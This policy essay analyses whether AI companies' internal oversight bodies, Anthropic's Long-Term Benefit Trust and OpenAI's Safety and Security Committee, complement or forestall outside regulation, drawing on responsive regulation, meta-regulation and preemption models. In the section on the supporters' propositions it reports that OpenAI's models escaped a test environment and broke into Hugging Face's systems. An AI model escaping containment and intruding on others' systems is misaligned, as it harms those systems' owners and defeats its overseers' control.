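# Do Oversight Bodies Inside AI Companies Complement or Displace Outside Regulation?

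## The bodies, the rules outside them and the disputed question

An embedded oversight body is a group inside a company's legal structure, independent of management on paper, with power to appoint directors or to review or stop decisions about safety. The best-known examples in AI belong to two frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which elects a majority of its board. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can halt the release of a model. People disagree about how such bodies affect external regulation, meaning binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces. Supporters say they add informed, fast oversight that outside regulators lack. Critics say they lend respectability to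 self-governance, deflect calls for law and give way once enough money is at stake.

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs): for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement of its structure, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue the directors of an ordinary corporation, and the company often pays directors in its own shares. The PBC form gives directors legal room to consider other people, but stockholders still decide who sits on the board. They can remove a director who lawfully delays a profitable model for the public's sake. Anthropic argues for going further because of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people who are not party to a transaction. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with an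 AI company over its terms. An embedded body gives someone other than the investors power over the directors or over the decision itself.

### The Trust and the committee

The Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and hold a special class of stock that lets them appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic describes their work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership, so they influence any single model mostly through the directors they have appointed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers on the design, says that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's shares began trading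 publicly in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

The SSC acts directly on decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a PBC under the nonprofit's control, on conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, effectively has the right to approve the company's safety and security actions, and can stop a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. Most of the nonprofit's other directors do, although Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review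 of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC chair, not serve on that board. KPBS (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School as saying the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

The SSC can act on an individual release, while trustees who object to one have to persuade the directors or replace them.

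### Other kinds of oversight

Several arrangements resemble an embedded body without being one, and the closest is the ordinary independent director. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General calls for a majority of the company's board to be independent directors, meaning people who are neither employees nor managers and who have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who qualifies. Independence in this sense describes a director's ties and confers no separate power, and in most corporations stockholders still elect the independent directors. The Trust is an embedded body, but the directors it elects are ordinary directors once they take their seats, with duties to stockholders as well as to their company's mission.

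Internal safety teams consist of employees, and management can overrule or dissolve them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the disagreement. Management can reorganize such a team on its own authority, but the nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

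Outside evaluators work for another organization and test models or inspect practices with the access a developer grants them. They can report what they find, but they have no vote. The term "embedded evaluators" can mislead, because these evaluators may work in the company's offices while remaining outside its legal structure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic is willing to host them.

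A public regulator gets its power from law, binds every company that the law covers and can impose penalties. OpenAI's SSC is an inside body, but a public authority helps keep it in place. California's attorney general used an existing power to supervise charities to write the SSC's authority into an enforceable agreement. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major transactions, and can take disputes to a San Francisco court. The agreement binds only OpenAI, however, and the duty to supervise charities gives the attorney general no comparable power over a developer that was never a charity.

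### The rules outside in December 2026

In the United States, the binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. OpenAI wrote one such framework to satisfy both California's statute, SB 53, and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, and breaching it exposes the company to penalties in California, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government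 block dangerous models. Meanwhile, federal practice depends on developers' consent. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that a presidential order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Williams (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order*, confirms that the process is voluntary. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

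### Complement, displace or neither

An embedded body complements outside regulation if it makes that regulation more likely, stronger or better informed than it would have been without the body, and displaces it if it makes regulation later, weaker or less likely. Both claims compare the actual world with one that has the same companies, politicians and accidents but no embedded body. Nobody can observe that second world, so the fact that a bill passed or failed while a body existed does not prove that the body affected the outcome.

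The body may also have no effect on regulation. Legislators respond to disasters, elections and lobbying, and many of them may never have considered who elects Anthropic's directors. No effect is a sensible starting assumption, since both other answers need a mechanism and some evidence that it operated.

Timing is a poor guide to whether these bodies complement or displace regulation, because weak law can lead companies to create them. Anthropic said it created the Trust partly because the laws and norms that restrain other industries with large externalities "have yet to catch up with AI". Morley and colleagues attribute the same view to the founders. If companies create these bodies where law is weak, the two will occur together even when the bodies do nothing to keep the law weak. Better evidence of displacement would be a lawmaker who cites a body as the reason for holding off on regulation,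 or a bill that loses a provision after a company points to its own committee.

Both effects can also occur together. A committee's findings might give legislators the detail they need for a good statute, but also persuade them that they can wait two years to write it. The law would then be better informed but later, and whether that is better overall depends on what happens in those two years.

The September accord can be read as evidence for either side. The companies have since agreed on target dates, and each aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Board oversight has become part of federal policy. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism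 and "police yourselves". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. This looks like displacement of outside regulation. Yet the accord leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and by early December members of Congress had proposed stricter bills than any before. A supporter can therefore call the committees a first layer on which a statute will build. It is also quite possible that an administration with little appetite for regulation would have settled for voluntary terms even without the Trust or the SSC, in which case those bodies did not displace regulation.

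### Six propositions

The dispute becomes more tractable in pieces. Supporters rely on three propositions:

- Embedded bodies know more about a company's models and conduct than regulators do.
- They can act faster than regulators.
- They use the powers they have.

Critics rely on three others:

- The existence of a body makes self-governance look adequate, whatever the body does. This effect is legitimation.
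- Embedded bodies reduce the demand for law. A company that regulates itself just enough for nobody to seek or pass a statute is forestalling, which economists call preemption.
- The bodies yield to investors or competitors.

The formal documents support the supporters' argument about knowledge. Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality. At OpenAI, the SSC's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. But a body with a right to information may not receive it or understand it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of whether the SSC had heard about the earlier containment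 failures, and none that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before Congress, would narrow the regulator's disadvantage by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

The claim about speed is strong when the comparison is with a legislature. In September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged Congress unlikely to act on AI's gravest risks before the November elections, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even AEI favours mandatory transparency partly because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The advantage over an existing regulator is less clear. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost at once.

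Outsiders cannot easily check whether the bodies use their powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the agreement governing the Trust is not public. Kolter has testified that the SSC formally asked for a delay to a model twice and met no pushback. That could mean the company accepts the committee's authority, or that neither delay hurt the company enough for anyone to resist. Supporters who say the bodies use their powers and critics who say they yield can therefore both be right about one body, which may act when caution does the company little harm and yield when it does more. The bodies do face pressure to yield. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience.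 Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about OpenAI's overlapping boards, said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Pressure could also come from inside the company, since Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders, with the employees, to overrule the Trust.

Legitimation concerns what people believe, while reduced demand for law concerns what they ask for. A voter may think well of the SSC and still want a statute as a backstop. A legislator may think the committee is useless and still cite it as a reason to shelve a bill. Both claims are about politics, whereas the claims about knowledge, speed, use and yielding are about what happens inside the company. Evidence about one group of claims does not settle the other.

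Suppose a safety committee learns that a new model can guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid, and blocks its release over the investors' objections. The committee was informed, quick and firm, and it prevented a disaster. But a senator who has been drafting a licensing bill then decides that the industry can regulate itself, and drops the bill, which would also have bound a rival with no committee. Suppose the rival then sets up a committee with no staff, no access and no veto. That committee fails every test the supporters propose, but it has no political effect because no legislator hears of it. If the rival's lobbyists start to mention it in hearings, it may hurt the next bill as much as the first committee hurt the senator's. The senator might also have reacted to the blocked release in the opposite way, by concluding that other developers need a law because only one committee's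 vote kept such a dangerous model from the public.

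## Theories in which regulators work through a company's own overseers

Since the 1980s, some scholars have argued that oversight inside companies can strengthen outside regulation. In their view, a public authority achieves more by supervising how companies police themselves than by trying to write and enforce every rule itself. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the best-known version of this argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted to move past the dispute between advocates of strong state regulation and advocates of deregulation, and argued that because state regulation and self-regulation depend on each other in practice, the useful question is how to mix them.

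### Persuasion with a threat behind it

They start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game that the political scientist John Scholz used to describe enforcement. A company can comply or evade, and a regulator can cooperate or enforce the rules strictly. In a single round, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. When the same two sides meet repeatedly, the regulator can escape the dilemma with a strategy called tit-for-tat, in which it cooperates first, punishes the company for cheating, and forgives it once it complies again. A company that cheats then gains for one round but is worse off afterwards.

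Braithwaite's fieldwork with coal, drug and nursing-home companies led him to the same advice. Some managers respected the law or thought a rule was right, and they obeyed costly rules even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Treating these managers as suspects made them resentful and less willing to police themselves. Other managers took advantage of any regulator who relied on persuasion alone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War. He held that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was credible.

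The enforcement pyramid puts this advice into practice. Its wide base is persuasion, followed by a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up only when a company resists. A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. Its base is self-regulation, and the next level is enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and a public authority approves and enforces them. The top two levels are conventional regulation, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment.

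Intermediate penalties matter as much as the harshest one. A regulator whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air can almost never use it, and the station knows this. Companies also gain from stalling, because bargaining postpones the cost of compliance and may win concessions. Penalties that rise with each refusal remove that gain. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that the tougher the final sanction, the more cases a regulator can settle by persuasion, and that self-regulation weakens when the state gives up its harshest options.

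The evidence for this was suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals, and a regulator may never punish anyone either because it is formidable or because it is timid.

In this scheme, a safety committee sits at the base of the pyramid, and it is most useful when managers believe that ignoring it will bring something worse from outside. American frontier developers have mixed reasons to believe this. State laws carry penalties, but federal review of new models is voluntary and there is no federal licence to revoke. The proposed SAFE AI Act would put the power to halt models at the top of the pyramid. If the television example is a guide, companies would take that power seriously only if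 officials also had lesser penalties to use first.

### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

Under enforced self-regulation, each company drafts rules for its own circumstances, and the regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. Outside groups can comment at this stage. Once the rules are approved, breaking them is against the law. The company then sets up a compliance group to inspect its operations, and government inspectors mostly check whether that group is independent and tough.

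The central rule of the design is that the compliance group's director must tell the regulator when managers overrule the group. Failing to do so is a crime. Routine reports remain confidential so that staff will write them frankly. A company therefore keeps its privacy as long as it follows the group's advice.

The case for relying on insiders is that they know more than regulators, and two examples from the drug industry support it. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Elsewhere, a medical director suspected a scientist of running only 10 safety trials and inventing another 90. He could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug the scientist had used. But Ayres and Braithwaite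 warn that companies commonly ignore voluntary compliance groups whose advice costs money and brings no early return, so they want the state to enforce that advice.

Parts of the scheme already existed in 1992, though no industry had all of it. American coal mines submitted their own plans for supporting tunnel roofs for government approval. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for departing from the company's approved plan. California's SB 53 similarly penalizes frontier developers for breaching their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't require an agency to approve those frameworks first.

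Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they have no fully satisfactory answer to the objection that companies will write rules that suit themselves, and they expect company lawyers to study the drafts more closely than any official will. But they argue that companies already find loopholes in general rules, and that prosecutors can more easily prove a breach of a short rule written for one company. They would also have legislators set minimum standards that no company's rules could undercut, and impose strict default rules on companies that fail to write adequate ones. They think some limits should not be negotiable, such as the maximum concentration of coal dust in a mine, which they would set nationally even if some mines had to close.

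This reply works only if officials can recognize a weak rule. A mining inspector has seen many mine roofs, but an official reading a developer's threshold for dangerous biological capability may have few comparable cases and may need help from people who work for the developer or its rivals. Minimum standards reduce this difficulty, but somebody in government still has to know enough to write them.

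Managers can also weaken a compliance group without formally overruling it, by cutting its budget, moving its staff or giving them bad offices. Ayres and Braithwaite would let compliance executives, instead of plant managers, decide compliance staff's pay and promotion. They also suggest requiring a company to tell the regulator when it dismisses a compliance director, and why. The Trust and the SSC have an advantage because their members do not depend on a manager for promotion. The California agreement requires notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, which serves much the same purpose as notice of a dismissal. Neither protection gives a committee staff who can check what managers tell it.

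### Inspecting the control

Meta-regulation is a broader name for public regulation of how companies regulate themselves. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) defines it as deliberate efforts to induce firms to create their own internal regulations. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) presents it as an alternative to the conventional choice between leaving businesses alone and controlling them by threat of sanctions. The legal scholar Christine Parker, quoted in *Reflexive Governance, Regulation and Meta-Regulation* (Scott, 2010), adds that law should link a company's capacity to regulate itself with its commitment to doing so. Self-regulation at an AI company is of little use unless its safety team can test the models and its managers and board care about the findings.

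In this method, the regulator sets a goal, the company builds a control to reach it, and the regulator inspects the control. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, show how this works in American meat processing. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a poor way to find microbes. Under rules that the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each firm must trace its production on a flow chart and identify the hazards at every stage. It picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each, and decides how often to check. It must also plan what to do when something exceeds a limit, and keep records of all this. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but it can read the plan and the records, take its own samples, and act against firms whose plans are inadequate or whose meat is contaminated.

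Coglianese and Lazer recommend meta-regulation where two simpler approaches fail. If officials can easily measure the harm, they can limit it and let the firm choose how to comply. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe the technology. Meta-regulation makes most sense when the harm is hard to measure and the firms differ or change quickly. Frontier AI fits that description well, because no one can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe and a testing method may be out of date within months.

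A small model in the same article shows when a company needs outside pressure. Let *C* be the cost of making a plan and *M* the company's net gain from carrying it out, which it learns only after planning. *P₁* is the expected penalty for making no plan, and *P₂* the expected penalty for making one and then ignoring it. With no penalties, the company plans only if the expected value of *M* exceeds *C*. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving $1 million, with no gain otherwise, is worth $100,000, so the company will pay up to that amount to look for the saving. If planning costs more than its expected gain but the plan would be profitable, the law only needs to require planning. If *M* is negative, the company will carry out the plan only when *P₂* is larger than the loss.

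Suppose a developer's tests show that it should delay a model for two months, at a cost of $500 million, mainly to protect people who are not its customers. A law that only requires testing will produce a report but no delay. An expected penalty of more than $500 million would make delay the less expensive choice, and a committee with the power to delay the model could impose the delay itself. The committee's veto would then serve the same purpose as *P₂*, but before the harm occurs. The penalty would also help the committee, because its members could tell investors that obeying them costs less than the penalty. This is about the most exact version of the case for complementarity, and it depends on the veto holding when the cost is high.

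Fiona Simon's book *Meta-Regulation in Practice* criticizes the theory through a long case study of Australian electricity regulation. Coglianese replies that the regulators in that case were "passive, defensive, and weak" and were not practising meta-regulation at all. That may be true, but if every failure counts as abdication, no evidence can count against the theory. The fairer conclusion is that meta-regulation needs a regulator strong enough to inspect and punish, so lacking one is a bad reason for a government to adopt it.

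### Can an inside body be the third party?

The Australian study found that regulators cooperated more with companies when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, repeatedly sent the same inspectors and hired many of them from that industry. These conditions build trust, but they also make corruption and capture more likely. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a handful of companies and would probably have to recruit from them. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved.

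Tripartism supplies one. Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organization, three things:

- access to all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

In a unionized factory, the workers' safety representative would walk round with the inspector, receive the report and join the meetings that follow. If the inspector declined to prosecute, the representative could prosecute instead.

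The Trust and the SSC do badly on the first test. They may learn things inside the companies that no regulator knows, but the test concerns access to the regulator's information, including its inspection reports and letters to the company. Ayres and Braithwaite also want every member of the group to have this access, so that members can tell whether their representative has become too lenient. The published accounts of the Trust and the SSC describe no such right, and neither body has a wider membership to inform.

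Neither OpenAI's SSC nor Anthropic's trustees would become a third party by joining their company's negotiations with a regulator. If a regulator met OpenAI to discuss a dangerous model, the SSC's chair might well attend, but would be there to represent the company. Anthropic's trustees are less involved, since they choose directors and leave such dealings to the company.

Unlike a regulator, neither the SSC nor the trustees have standing to sue under a safety statute. But the SSC can use its power over releases, and the trustees their power over directors, without waiting for a court, as a plaintiff must. Each power applies to only one company, however, and using it produces no public judgment that other developers must follow.

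Both bodies differ most from the third party in the theory in how they are appointed. Ayres and Braithwaite expect companies to try to capture public interest groups as well as regulators. Adding a guardian to watch each guardian would never end, so they rely on groups competing for the seat and candidates within each group competing to represent it. They call this contestable guardianship, after the idea that even a dominant firm will keep its prices down if a rival could easily enter the market.

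If a company must spend *L* to win over the regulator and *L* to win over each of *N* groups, capture costs (*N* + 1)*L* instead of *L*, but the company gains no more from it. If new groups can keep forming, the company can never be sure that it has won them all over. The model is crude, since influence rarely has a fixed price, but it explains why the chance that a group will be replaced matters more than the good character of whoever holds the seat.

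This theory relies on rivals to keep guardians honest, but no union or consumer group can compete for the seats of Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, or of the SSC's members, who come from OpenAI's nonprofit board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can challenge the trustees, but this is the wrong kind of competition for the theory because the Trust is supposed to limit stockholders' influence.

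Outside groups have faults too. A campaigning group may prefer a public fight to a workable settlement, and Scholz found that workplace-safety enforcement was less effective in American states where labour filed more complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that weak enforcement may have caused the complaints. They also argue that groups fight hardest when they are shut out, because a group that cannot see the evidence cannot tell a cooperative company from a cheating one. That is a reason to give AI companies' critics more access, though access may not make them more moderate.

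The Trust and the SSC therefore fit the theory better as internal compliance groups, with more formal power than a drug company's inspectors. A regulator could work through them but would still need an outside third party.

### When the structure becomes the proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American employment law raises a harder problem, which is that the companies subject to a law help determine what it means after it has passed. Edelman and colleagues call this legal endogeneity. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, studied how courts judge compliance with anti-discrimination laws. Employers had responded to those laws by creating grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. People inside the companies came to treat these structures as signs of compliance, and judges later did the same.

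Internal compliance structures can weaken outside regulation even if they do not work. Hetzler, in a review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), summarizes the book's view of corporate diversity programmes as "little more than cosmetic compliance" that often exists alongside discrimination. The law formally remains in effect, but an employer can satisfy a court by showing it a procedure. An AI safety committee could weaken regulation in the same way, without delaying any bill, if judges or regulators took its existence, or its approval of a release, as evidence that the developer had been careful.

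In Edelman's account, symbolic compliance thrives where the law is ambiguous, outcomes are hard to measure, and lawyers and other intermediaries interpret what the law requires. Coglianese and Lazer's main reason for regulating management instead of results is also that outcomes are hard to measure. Meta-regulation is therefore most attractive where officials are most likely to mistake a procedure for a result.

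There are replies to this problem, though none removes it. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' versions of the law do not always harm equality at work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves open under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. A committee that a company created for show may gain members who take the job seriously. The evidence also comes from judges in discrimination cases, and a specialist regulator with only a few developers to watch could look much more closely than those judges do.

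The best defence is to test the result separately from the paperwork. Meat inspectors, for example, can take their own samples. Braithwaite interviewed a drug-company manager who secretly added understrength product to the samples in his own laboratory to see whether his staff would notice. A regulator could similarly test a developer's overseers, for instance by planting a known dangerous capability in a test model and checking whether the warning reached the committee. If the committee missed it, its existence would be hard to present as proof of safety.

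### When the theory predicts complementarity

Under responsive regulation, if a company's own overseers do their job, officials should stay near the base of the pyramid and intervene less, and this counts as a success. Some critics would call that displacement. But the theory also holds that officials should keep their powers intact while using them less, so that they can step in when the overseers fail. This assumes that such powers exist or that companies expect them soon. The theory does not explain how the powers come into being, or whether a company can do just enough to stop a legislature from creating them. Economic models of forestalling address the second question.

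Where a public authority does have power, the theory predicts that an embedded body will complement it under these conditions:

- The law sets the goal and a minimum standard, and officials have a range of penalties that they are willing to use.
- The body can stop managers when stopping them is expensive, and someone must tell the regulator if managers override it.
- The regulator tests models and inspects the company itself, and gives no credit for a committee's mere existence.
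- An outside group has the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue, and other groups can compete to replace it.

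## Economic models of self-regulation that forestalls law

Economists have studied the stage before a public authority has any power to act, when a law is only a possibility and a company can make it less likely by restraining itself first. Most of their models concern pollution, where a factory that cuts its emissions a little may avoid a law that would make it cut them a lot. The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer that creates a safety committee, although a committee is a much less definite concession than a chimney filter.

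### A bargain with the regulator

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a negotiation between a regulator and either one polluting company or a representative of a whole industry. The two sides bargain over how much pollution the company will cut. If they fail to agree, a law binding the company follows with some fixed probability. De Vries (2011), in *On Coordination of Abatement*, points out that the model assumes both sides can gain by avoiding legislation. For example, a company may find a flexible agreement cheaper than a rigid law, and the regulator gets a guaranteed improvement rather than a possible one.

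A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), shows that a deal that benefits both sides always exists when only one company is involved. The agreed cut in pollution is generally larger when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

Suppose a law would bring 10 units of safety and has an even chance of passing. The company's cost is the square of the safety it provides, so the law would cost it 100, and its expected cost is 50. It will accept any agreement up to about 7.1 units, which also costs 50. A regulator who cares only about safety will refuse anything below 5 units, the average result of waiting for the law, so they will settle between 5 and 7.1. If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, they would settle between 1 and 3.2.

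The agreement replaces the law, but expected safety does not fall as long as the regulator wants safety and can refuse a bad deal.

The value of a voluntary agreement also depends on the law the legislature would otherwise pass. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, replaced the fixed probability of legislation with a legislator who weighs public welfare against campaign contributions from the polluting company. In this model, lobbying makes the law too weak. If the company always keeps its promises, some agreement is better than that law, because to save the cost of lobbying the company will accept a stricter target than the law would set. The right benchmark for a voluntary commitment is therefore the law that would pass after lobbying, rather than an ideal statute.

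### Making a campaign not worth its cost

A company can also act alone. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers who want stricter rules then decide whether to enter politics, which takes time and money. If they enter, both sides compete for influence over the law. Companies can therefore keep consumers out of politics by giving them part of what they want in advance. The result depends on how much time and money entering politics takes, since consumers who could campaign for free would have no reason to settle for less than they want.

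Maxwell and colleagues also used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership rose. This supports the claim that companies respond to political threats, but it does not show that their restraint stopped any particular law.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, used a simpler version with an industry, an advocacy group and a regulator:

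1. The industry chooses a level of restraint, which it cannot later reverse.
2. The group decides whether to pay for a campaign.
3. If the group campaigns, the regulator proposes a law, which passes with a known probability. If the law fails, the industry's restraint stays in place.

The following numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates about AI. Suppose a law would bring 10 units of safety, and a campaign for it costs advocates the equivalent of 3 units and succeeds half the time. If the company voluntarily provides *s* units, the law would add only 10 − *s*, so advocates campaign only if 0.5(10 − *s*) > 3. At *s* = 4, the expected gain equals the cost, so providing 4 units forestalls the law.

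Without the offer, advocates campaign and expected safety is 5, but the cost of the campaign reduces their payoff to 2. With the offer, safety is 4 for certain and they spend nothing, so their payoff is 4. If each unit of safety costs the company one unit, the company also gains, because it pays 4 instead of an expected 5.

If a law would bring its supporters *B* units of benefit, a campaign for it costs them *k* and the chance of success is *p*, the smallest offer that forestalls the law is *s* = *B* − *k*/*p*. The company can offer less when the campaign is more expensive or less likely to succeed. If *k*/*p* is at least *B*, the company does not need to offer anything.

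Economists commonly expect a stronger threat to produce more voluntary action, much as the enforcement pyramid suggests. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who hold this view. Lyon and Maxwell found that the relationship can run in either direction. Suppose a campaign costs only 1 and the company's costs again rise with the square of the safety it provides:

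| Chance that the law passes | Offer needed to forestall it | Cost of that offer | Expected cost of the law | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 | 11 | 15 | Forestall |
| 50% | 8 | 64 | 50 | Offer nothing |
| 90% | 8.9 | 79 | 90 | Forestall |

When a law is unlikely to pass, its advocates are easy to satisfy. When it is almost certain to pass, the company offers them nearly everything the law would require and still saves a little. When the odds are in between, the company prefers to risk the law passing.

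Companies may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost its advocates. In the first example, an offer of 4 deters a group whose campaign costs 3, but a group whose campaign costs only 2 would hold out for 6. A cautious company might therefore offer 6. Lyon and Maxwell use this uncertainty to explain why some American companies cut greenhouse gases while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. Anthropic created the Trust when Congress had no frontier AI law in prospect, but for the same reason, that timing is poor evidence about whether the company hoped to forestall one.

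### When forestalling is harmless

In the example, expected safety falls from 5 to 4 while the advocates become better off. Whether the public gains depends on who pays for campaigns. If everyone who benefits from safety shares the cost of campaigning, a certain 4 is better for them than an expected 5 minus the campaign's cost of 3. But if a small organization pays for the campaign, the millions of people who would benefit from the law lose one unit of expected safety and save nothing.

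Advocates can therefore welcome, in good faith, an offer that leaves the public less safe. Any offer that delivers between 2 and 5 units leaves the public less safe if it stops the campaign. If it delivers less than 2, the advocates themselves would have done better to campaign.

If the offer appears to provide a safety level of 4 but provides only 1, advocates don't campaign, because they believe the gain would no longer exceed the cost. Safety falls from 5 to 1, and their payoff falls from 2 to 1. Had they known the truth, they would have campaigned, because the gain would have been 0.5(10 − 1) = 4.5, more than the cost of 3.

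The offer must also stay in place if advocates campaign for a law. If the company can withdraw it as soon as anyone starts lobbying, a failed campaign leaves advocates with nothing. Their expected payoff from campaigning is then 2, the same as if the company had never made an offer, so an offer of 2 is enough to stop them from campaigning. The advocates gain nothing from the arrangement, and expected safety falls from 5 to 2.

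| Case | Expected safety | Advocates' net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, and advocates campaign | 5 | 2 |
| Offer of 4, fully delivered | 4 | 4 |
| Offer that looks like 4 but delivers 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offer of 2 that ends if anyone campaigns | 2 | 2 |

Thomas Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) argues that self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public, because if an industry does too little, activists can use the money they saved to press for more. This argument is good where people can see the shortfall and the political opportunity remains open. In the case of the false offer, it implies that the damage lasts only until someone discovers the truth. The argument is much weaker if nobody discovers it, or if legislators have lost interest by the time someone does.

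### When a regulator can wait

A law can also come late because officials wait to see what a company will do. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model the interaction over time between a company that can restrain itself, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who can step in. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. An official who hopes that a company will solve a problem on its own has a reason to postpone an expensive rule, and the public stays exposed to the problem in the meantime.

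Whether activism helps activists or companies depends on whether the regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activism helps activists and hurts companies. With an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to forestall public regulation, and activism helps companies and hurts activists. This is probably because the companies' voluntary restraint then replaces a rule that the activists would have preferred, whereas without an active regulator there is no rule to replace.

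This distinction separates the two sides of the AI debate fairly well. Those who think Congress would have done nothing can regard pressure for a safety committee as pure gain, while those who think a strong statute was close should worry that the committee is a less demanding substitute.

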